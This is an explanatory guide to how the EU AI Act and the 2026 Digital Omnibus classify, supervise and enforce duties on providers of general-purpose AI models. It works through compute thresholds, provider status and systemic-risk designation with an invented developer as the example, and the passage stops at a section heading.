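# How the EU classifies providers of general-purpose AI models and holds them to account

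## The law, the institutions and the dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are products such as chatbots, exam-scoring software or tools that sort job applications. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many of those products. Companies that provide such models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act classes the most advanced models as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the model providers itself.

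The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the duties of model providers unchanged but changed who supervises the products that those companies build on their own models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the whole Act, with additions in green and deletions in red.

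### What an EU regulation is

An EU regulation applies as it stands in all 27 member states. The last article of the Omnibus states this in the standard wording, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive, the other main type of EU law, sets a result that each country must reach by passing its own law, so the details vary. The AI Act is a regulation, so a developer in California and a regulator in Madrid work from the same text, although member states still choose their own authorities and set some of the penalties.

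The Commission proposes regulations. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, amend and adopt them. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Summaries of the proposal still circulate and can mislead. For instance, an April 2026 set of answers from the European Commission describes a plan to tie the start of the rules for high-risk systems to the availability of technical standards, but the lawmakers adopted fixed dates instead.

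A regulation opens with numbered recitals that give the lawmakers' reasons. The articles that follow are binding, as are any annexes. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can do this through a download, a cloud service or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model).

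### Models, systems and the companies around them

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, quoting recital 97, explain that a model is a component and becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, the trained network behind a chatbot is a model, and the chatbot itself is a system. An AI agent, which can carry out actions as well as produce text, typically falls under the rules for both models and systems, because it contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface.

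According to *General-purpose AI models*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before market release.

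The duties depend on what a company does with a model or system:

- A provider develops a model or a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.
- A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model. The model is often another company's, but the legal definition also covers a company that builds on its own.
- A downstream modifier changes another company's model, for example by training it further, and may become a provider of a model itself.
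- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

The running example is an invented US developer with €2 billion in yearly turnover. It is training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. The company plans to sell access to the model in the EU and to run its own chatbot on it.

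That company is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. If a Spanish software firm buys access to the model and builds a tool for screening job applicants, the firm is a downstream provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool is a deployer. Neither takes on the duties of a model provider just by building on the model or using the tool.

### What each institution does

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules for model providers, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office belongs to the Commission's digital department, as the law firm Steptoe notes, and is not a separate agency. Article 3 defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. An AI Office decision is therefore a Commission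 decision, and a company that wanted to challenge it in court would have to sue the Commission.

It is reasonable to worry about the office's capacity. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added a requirement that it have "adequate resources", and a recital mentions enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither provision affects the budgetary procedure, so neither guarantees a particular number of staff.

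The AI Board and the scientific panel have advisory roles. The Board consists of one representative from each member state. It gives an opinion on the code of practice, which is a voluntary way for model providers to show compliance. The Commission must take "utmost account" of that opinion when assessing whether the code covers providers' duties, but the Board cannot overrule the Commission. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who support both the AI Office and national authorities and can send the office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. The Commission reported in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026.

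Each member state must have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that test and certify high-risk systems, so companies rarely deal with it as model providers. The market surveillance authority investigates, and it can demand documents, data sets and source code from providers of AI systems, order corrections and impose penalties. Countries with several market surveillance authorities must name one as a single point of contact. The deadline for designating authorities was 2 August 2025, yet in spring 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those eight still awaited a final national decision. The list may have been out of date for some countries. For AI systems that the EU's own institutions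 use, the European Data Protection Supervisor does the job of a national authority.

The Court of Justice of the European Union gives the final interpretation of the Act. It consists of two courts, the General Court and the Court of Justice. A company that challenges a Commission decision normally starts in the General Court and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. National courts hear disputes over national authorities' decisions and can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Act, but they cannot annul a Commission decision.

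### When the rules began to apply

The Act came into application in stages, and the Omnibus moved some of the later ones.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers; AI Office powers over certain AI systems; transparency rules for AI systems |
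| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

For a year, model providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce, because the duties and the enforcement powers are in different parts of the law, with different start dates. The duties are in Chapter V, which Article 113 brought forward to August 2025. The Commission's powers of investigation are in Chapter IX, which had no early date and so applied only from the general date, 2 August 2026. An express exception delayed Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, until the same day.

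In the interim, providers of the most advanced models already had to notify the Commission of those models. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which the AI Office worked with these providers on how they assess and reduce risk. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and expects to intensify them. Its formal powers, which range from requests for information to fines and withdrawal of a model from the market, are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

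Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to take the steps needed to comply. The Omnibus rewrote the second paragraph of Article 111 and added a fourth, but both concern AI systems, and the deadline for models did not change. The extra time depends on when each model was launched, so a developer that launched one model in June 2025 and another in September 2025 has until August 2027 for the first but had duties for the second from the day of launch. The example company is still training its model, so it gets no extra time.

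The new fourth paragraph matters to a model provider that also runs a generative product. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video had to mark the output as artificial from 2 August 2026, but if the system was on the market before that date, they had until 2 December 2026.

### Who supervises what after the Omnibus

The Commission, not national authorities, supervises every provider of a general-purpose AI model in that role, and the Omnibus did not change this.

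The Act originally left most AI systems to national authorities. *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the old wording, which gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" a system when the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. That paragraph did not make those powers exclusive, but the adopted text makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems, as the marked passages on the European Commission's *Article 75* page show.

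The first group consists of systems built on a general-purpose AI model where the same provider developed both. The Omnibus widened this to providers within the same undertaking, a term of EU law for a single economic unit, which can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. A developer cannot move its chatbot out of the AI Office's reach by putting it in a sister company. Some systems stay with other authorities even so:

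- systems related to products under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III)
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, so far as they fall under the special rule in Article 74(6)
- systems for the administration of justice (part of point 8 of Annex III)

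The second group consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act. This applies regardless of who developed the model. Examination of such a system starts with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. According to recital 32, the authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

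In both groups the AI Office supervises the provider of the system. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking.

In the running example, the AI Office supervises the US company's model and its chatbot. A Spanish authority supervises the Spanish firm's recruitment tool, which runs on the same model, and the national authority where the supermarket chain operates supervises how the chain uses the tool. Two products that run on the same model can thus have different supervisors because different companies built them. Before the Omnibus passed, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported researchers' concern that the Act's mostly decentralised design could lead to uneven enforcement. The new Article 75 reduces that risk for model developers' own products, but not for products that other companies build on their models.

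The AI Office also has different powers over models and over systems. For systems in its charge, the new Articles 75a to 75d give it the powers of a market surveillance authority and additional powers. It can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep data. The articles on model providers, 88 to 94, contain no power to inspect premises, and the Omnibus did not change them. The AI Office could therefore inspect the US company's EU premises over its chatbot, but not over its model.

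Because the AI Office is in charge of the systems in these two groups, providers of high-risk ones must report serious incidents to it instead of to a national authority. If a high-risk system needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and must assign it to approved testing bodies, at the provider's expense. The AI Office must notify a country's market surveillance authority before restricting a system in either group on that country's market or withdrawing it.

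A national authority can still send the AI Office a reasoned request if it has good reason to suspect a breach by the provider of a system the office supervises. The AI Office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why not. Under Article 88, national authorities can also ask the Commission to act against a model provider where their own work requires it. If the Spanish authority were investigating the recruitment tool and could not get the information it needed about the US company's model, it could ask the AI Office to enforce access. The office would then have 30 days to hand over whatever it considered relevant to whether the tool complied.

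## Working out whether a model is covered and who its provider is

No authority tells a company in advance that the AI Act's rules for model providers apply to it, so the company has to check for itself whether its model is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, whether the model is on the EU market and who counts as the provider. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm acts as the EU representative of model providers, concludes from these requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to have checked the criteria already.

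The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are the main aid for deciding whether a model is covered and who its provider is. They do not bind providers or the EU courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A company that departs from them therefore risks a dispute with the Commission, though it might win in court. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines regularly, but the July 2025 version still appears to be current.

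### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, regardless of how the company markets it. The article gives no figure or list of tasks that a company could check its model against.

The Commission filled that gap with an indicative criterion, which has two parts:

- The company used more than 10^23 FLOP to train the model. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication.
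- The model can generate language (as text or speech), or can generate images or video from text. Text includes computer code.

The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. It chose language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but considers them flexible enough to qualify.

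The Commission based the figure of 10^23 FLOP on recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. It looked at how much compute companies typically use to train models of about that size. Its consultation draft had a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and treated it as a presumption instead of an indicative criterion (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the models it had used to set the draft threshold were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

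The criterion and the recital can give different results. Among the eight models in the guidelines' annex, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because it was trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used about eleven times as much data.

It is a common mistake to treat 10^23 as a cut-off. A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it does in fact have the range that Article 3(63) describes. The guidelines' own examples show how often the criterion and the final answer differ:

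| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of internet text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Generates text but cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
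| Sharpens or repairs images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Models the weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

The answers for the specialised models depend on the assumption that each model can do only its own kind of task well. The Commission also treats the image-repair models as meeting the criterion, although the criterion's wording covers only images generated from text. So the Commission seems to read the second part of the criterion loosely and decide by the range of tasks a model can do.

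Companies also need to know what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (which builds a model's general abilities) as a single model, including later versions under new names. It chose this broad reading because nobody has found a good boundary between a minor update and a new model. A "new" release in late 2026 may therefore still have until August 2027 to comply, if it descends from a model that the same provider put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a release qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished details of its training.

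### How to count training compute

The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. For most models it means the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. To find out whether a model belongs in the stricter class, a company needs to count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the capabilities of that class if this cumulative total is above 10^25 FLOP.

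The cumulative count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It must also count the compute behind any existing model weights that it builds into its own model, so it cannot restart the count at zero by starting from another model. It can leave out:

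- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the model, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it, such as failed experiments
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from, a technique called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training
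- repeating calculations in order to save memory

The exclusion for parent models could matter a great deal, because a company can distil a capable model from a much larger one without adding the larger model's training compute to the new model's total. The compute used to generate the larger model's outputs does count, unless the resulting data is public.

For large dense language models, the guidelines offer a standard approximation:

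C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. For the invented US company, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

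That is 360 times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The company plans to sell a model that generates text and can do many tasks, so it can't realistically argue that the model falls outside the definition. The result is also above 10^25.

In the formula, D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. One model in the annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. The formula suits only dense models. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so putting the total into the formula overstates the compute. If the US company's model used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would be roughly 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for presuming that a model is in the stricter class.

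The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text a model processes at once. The guidelines treat this computation as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Practically every language model meets this condition, so it does not help a company recognise when very long inputs have made the formula inaccurate.

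The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the US company generated a trillion private tokens with a model the same size as its own, it would add about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of its total. If it kept only one token in ten, it would have to generate ten trillion to get a trillion, and would add 22%. An industry submission on the draft guidelines in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked the Commission to drop this part of the count, arguing that the compute spent on generating data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in the final training mix. The Commission kept the requirement to count this compute when the data is not public. The objection has some merit as a point about record-keeping, but without the requirement a company could move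 a growing share of its work into data generation and report none of it.

A company can instead calculate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they reach. The guidelines assume a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a common chip. With 20,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, the US company would need about 53 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

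Providers may choose any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. For the US company, a 30% margin gives a range of about 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25, and the model exceeds the same thresholds anywhere in that range. The Commission expects companies to make the estimate before the large pre-training run starts, because they have to plan and reserve the computing power by then anyway.

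### When a model reaches the EU market

A provider of a general-purpose model has duties only once it places the model on the EU market, apart from the early notification required for the stricter class. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there commercially for the first time, whether paid or free. The guidelines' examples include offering the model through downloads, cloud services or APIs, copying it onto a customer's own computers, and building it into a chatbot or mobile app. The US company would therefore place its model on the market by opening its chatbot to EU users, even if it never sold access to the model itself. An employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market does not become a provider.

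Providers based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. A developer can also become a provider in the EU through someone else's product. Suppose the US company supplies its model only to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. Under the guidelines, the model is on the EU market once the app is, and the US company is the model's provider.

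The US company can avoid this by excluding EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems intended for the EU. If the Canadian firm sells the app in France anyway, it becomes the provider of the model. It would then have to document how the model was trained, which it could hardly do without the US company's help. The guidelines do not specify whether a clause in the licence is enough or whether the developer must also block access from the EU.

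### Models that a company keeps to itself

The Commission also counts some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. Under the guidelines, internal use counts when the model is used for processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. In its later answers to common questions, the Commission wrote that internal use counts "at least" in these cases, so other internal uses may also count.

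Suppose the US company trains a second, stronger model and never releases it. If the company uses the model to decide which EU customers to ban, the use affects those people's rights and the model is probably covered. If researchers in California only run experiments on it, the model falls under the exclusion for research and development before release. It is harder to classify the model if the company's engineers use it to write the chatbot's software or to produce training data for the next model on sale. The guidelines do not define "essential", so one could argue either way about whether the model is covered in these cases.

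The Commission's reading is also open to challenge. The Act defines making a model available as "supply", and a company that keeps a model to itself does not obviously supply it to anyone. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally or people in the EU use the output of an internal system. It relies partly on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development only until a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. This argument works better for systems than for models, because a company can put a system into service for its own use, while the duties of model providers depend on placing a model on the market.

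Limited releases raise similar problems. In April 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, announced that its model Claude Mythos had far-reaching hacking capabilities, and gave a preview to a small group of mainly US companies instead of releasing it publicly. The Commission tried for weeks without success to get access, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

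Supplying a model to even one commercial customer in the EU probably places it on the EU market, because the definition sets no minimum number of customers. Supplying it to companies in the United States does not in itself do so. Giving a public agency access to test the model is harder to classify, because it may not be supply in the course of a commercial activity. In describing Anthropic's commitments under the voluntary code of practice, a Commission spokesperson said that companies must assess and reduce the risks of a service whether or not they offer it in Europe, GMT8 Press reported. The remark was about the code, so it does not settle when a model is placed on the EU market.

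### When several companies contribute to a model

A company can be the provider of a model that another organisation trained. For example, if a US company paid a Dutch laboratory to train a model and then sold it under its own brand, the US company would be the provider. If the US company uploaded the model to a website that hosts models for download, the website's operator would not become the provider. Under the guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself.

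In less clear cases, the provider depends on whose authority the model was trained under. The Commission considers contracts along with other factors, so a contract alone does not settle the question. The industry submission in the German lobby register had proposed going further and letting platform companies and model developers agree between themselves which of them is the provider. That would give companies more certainty, but it would also let a developer pass its duties to a partner that lacks the information or control to carry them out.

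Fine-tuning through an API is a common borderline case. The Spanish software firm might send its own training examples to the US company, which adjusts the model on its own computers and keeps the result. Either company could count as the one that modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the model's weights may be an important factor, which here points to the US company.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

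A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than one third as much compute as training the original model.

The Commission chose a share of the original compute instead of a fixed amount because processing the same additional data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. In 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications might meet the criterion at the time, but it expected the number to grow.

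One third of the US company's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 1.2 × 10^25. A firm that spends 5 × 10^24 on modifying the model stays below that figure and does not become a provider, while one that spends 1.5 × 10^25 does. A modifier may not know the original figure, however, and may be unable to estimate it. The guidelines then replace it with one of the general thresholds:

- For a systemic-risk model, meaning one in the stricter class, the modifier uses one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
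- For any other general-purpose model, it uses one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Taking the US company's model to be in the stricter class, the missing figure changes the result for the smaller modification:

| Modifier's compute (FLOP) | Original figure known: limit 1.2 × 10^25 | Original figure unknown: limit 3.3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | Provider | Provider |

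A modifier should therefore ask the original provider for the figure. If the parameter and token counts are public, the modifier can estimate the figure itself and must use that estimate. Some summaries get this wrong. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, for example, presents the fallback figures as the main rule, so a firm that relied on it could wrongly conclude that it is a provider.

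When a modifier becomes a provider, the original provider remains one. Both may have duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The modifier's ordinary documentation, copyright and training-data duties cover only the modification. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on the heavier duties for the whole modified model.

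Some companies already use far more than one third of the original model's compute to modify it. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor, a US maker of programming tools, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pre-training with data that emphasised code and then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a Cursor vice president said the original model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Cursor therefore used about three times the original compute, or nine times the limit. For the successor, Composer 2.5, handyai (2026) reported in *Model Drop* that Cursor's share was 85%, or nearly six times the original compute.

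Cursor may not have counted compute exactly as the guidelines require, but the margin is so large that the company would almost certainly be the provider of the modified models on the EU market. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell who has modified which model. Cursor did not mention Kimi in its launch announcement, and the connection became public after a developer noticed an internal model name in the software's responses.

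The main objection to the one-third rule is that it measures the compute used to modify a model instead of how much the model changes. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute has materially changed models' capabilities, and that "significant change" is a vague test. For example, removing a model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. Several firms could also modify a model in turn. If two each used 10^25 FLOP to modify the US company's model, both would stay below the limit, although together they would have added more than half of the original compute. The guidelines have no express rule for adding up such changes.

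The Commission could still treat a modifier below one third as a provider, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. But it has given modifiers reason to feel safe below that share. In its published answers about the guidelines, it wrote that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed it. A firm that had relied on this wording could reasonably complain if the Commission later treated it as a provider for a small but dangerous change.

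For systemic-risk models, the original provider's duties narrow the gap. The Commission justified the one-third threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risks. This implies that the provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, when it assesses its own model. Providers of other general-purpose models have no duty to assess systemic risk, so if a small modification made such a model much more dangerous, nobody might have that duty unless the Commission stepped in.

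## Working out whether a model has systemic risk

The invented US company now knows that its model is a general-purpose AI model and that training it takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It still has to find out whether the model belongs in the AI Act's stricter class. Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives two routes into that class:

- The model has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The classification then follows from the law itself.
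- The Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

### What the definitions require

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. The definition is relative and includes no list of dangerous abilities or minimum test score. A model could therefore match the best models when it is released and be far behind them two years later without having changed.

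Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the models.

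The AI Act is not entirely consistent on whether a model can pose systemic risk without high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 says it can, if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model whose "impact" is equivalent to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article. If the Commission designated a widely used model that lacked these capabilities, the provider would have a serious argument against the decision.

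Safeguards do not normally take a model out of the systemic-risk class. The European Commission treats them as a way to make the risk acceptable, so a provider claiming that its model poses no systemic risk has to show this for the model without its safeguards.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Companies would find it hard to compare their models with "the most advanced" ones, especially before training has finished. Article 51(2) therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold only shifts the burden of proof, although many summaries describe it as the definition of a systemic-risk model. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and according to Orrick the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The US company's model exceeds it by a factor of 3.6, so it counts as a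 systemic-risk model unless the company persuades the Commission otherwise.

The law does not presume that models below the 10^25 threshold fall outside the class. On the wording of Article 51, such a model is in the class automatically if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission is more lenient. In its published answers, it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it or to meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. In practice, only models above the threshold enter the class automatically, and the Commission has to find the others itself. The answers do not bind the courts, but a provider that followed them would have a good defence against a fine for the period before designation.

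### The criteria for designation

Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider before it designates a model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the wording. The annex does not weight the criteria, and it gives a figure only for business users. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment.

To see how the criteria work, suppose that the mixture-of-experts version of the US company's model, trained with about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, performs almost as well as the best models. Such performance is realistic at that level of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and describes it as near the state of the art in August 2025.

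**Parameters.** Anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model. For a closed model, the evidence is the provider's technical documentation. The annex does not specify whether to count all the parameters (here 400 billion) or only those used for each token (40 billion).

**Data.** One criterion in the annex is the quality or size of the data set. Size is easy to show in tokens, and this model's data set has 15 trillion, the same as the dense model's. Quality has no agreed measure, so the Commission would need evidence about sources, filtering and the share of specialist material such as code or scientific papers.

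Evidence of training **compute** can be a FLOP count or a combination of other figures, such as the cost, duration and energy use of training. The other figures help if the provider has published little. On the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, training the company's model would take just over five days instead of 53. This criterion favours the company, but it isn't decisive, because designation is partly meant for models below the threshold.

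**Inputs and outputs.** The Commission has to consider whether the model handles text, images or several kinds of material, what counts as state of the art for each kind, and whether the model works with special material such as biological sequences. Product documentation and tests can show what a model accepts and produces. The state of the art for each kind is harder to establish because the Commission has set no separate thresholds. This lack of thresholds matters for image models because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, did not identify any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

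**Benchmarks and autonomy.** This criterion covers how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. The Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission would need results for the model and the leading models tested under the same conditions, because a score can rise a lot if a model gets more attempts, more time to reason or access to a search engine. For the example model, scores close to those of the leading models on a broad set of such tests would be the best evidence that its capabilities are equivalent.

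**Market reach.** Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Customer records are the evidence for this. If 12,000 EU companies had accounts with the US company, the presumption would apply, though the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model. Downloads are a problem because a company that downloads a model may never register with anyone.

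**End users.** The last criterion is the number of registered end users, with no minimum. Account data would again be the main evidence, but it omits people who use a model without logging in or through another company's app. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published a collection of six external studies. One offers a framework for measuring and reporting how many people use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

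The Commission would have a reasonable case for designating the example model, based mainly on its test results and business customers. The result would be harder to predict for a model with strong scores in only one area, or with many users and average scores. The Commission can update the criteria through a delegated act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* shows, but it probably won't add more detail soon. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (February 2026) summarised press reports of an internal Commission document that gave low priority to specifying the qualitative criteria further.

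### A biology model that may escape designation

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose, however dangerous it is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) tests the rules on ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. The family has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and the smallest is free to download for non-commercial research.

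Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged, subjectively, that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledged that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. They argued that ESM3 meets several Annex XIII criteria, since it is a leading model of its kind and the annex mentions biological sequences. They nevertheless concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it. ESM3 does not generate human language, which is part of the Commission's test for a general-purpose model, and it resembles the specialised models that the Commission's guidelines exclude.

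Their legal conclusion seems right, but they overstate the training compute of the smallest version, which they put at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens. The guidelines' formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model and data set of that size, so the higher figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The smallest version, which is the freely available one, would then fall below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, making it still harder to bring under the Act.

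The reference to biological sequences also makes sense for a general model that can handle them alongside text, so it does not prove that lawmakers meant to cover purely biological models. A court could still read "significant generality" to include a wide range of tasks within biology, but the Commission has given no sign of reading it that way.

### Why the threshold is 10^25

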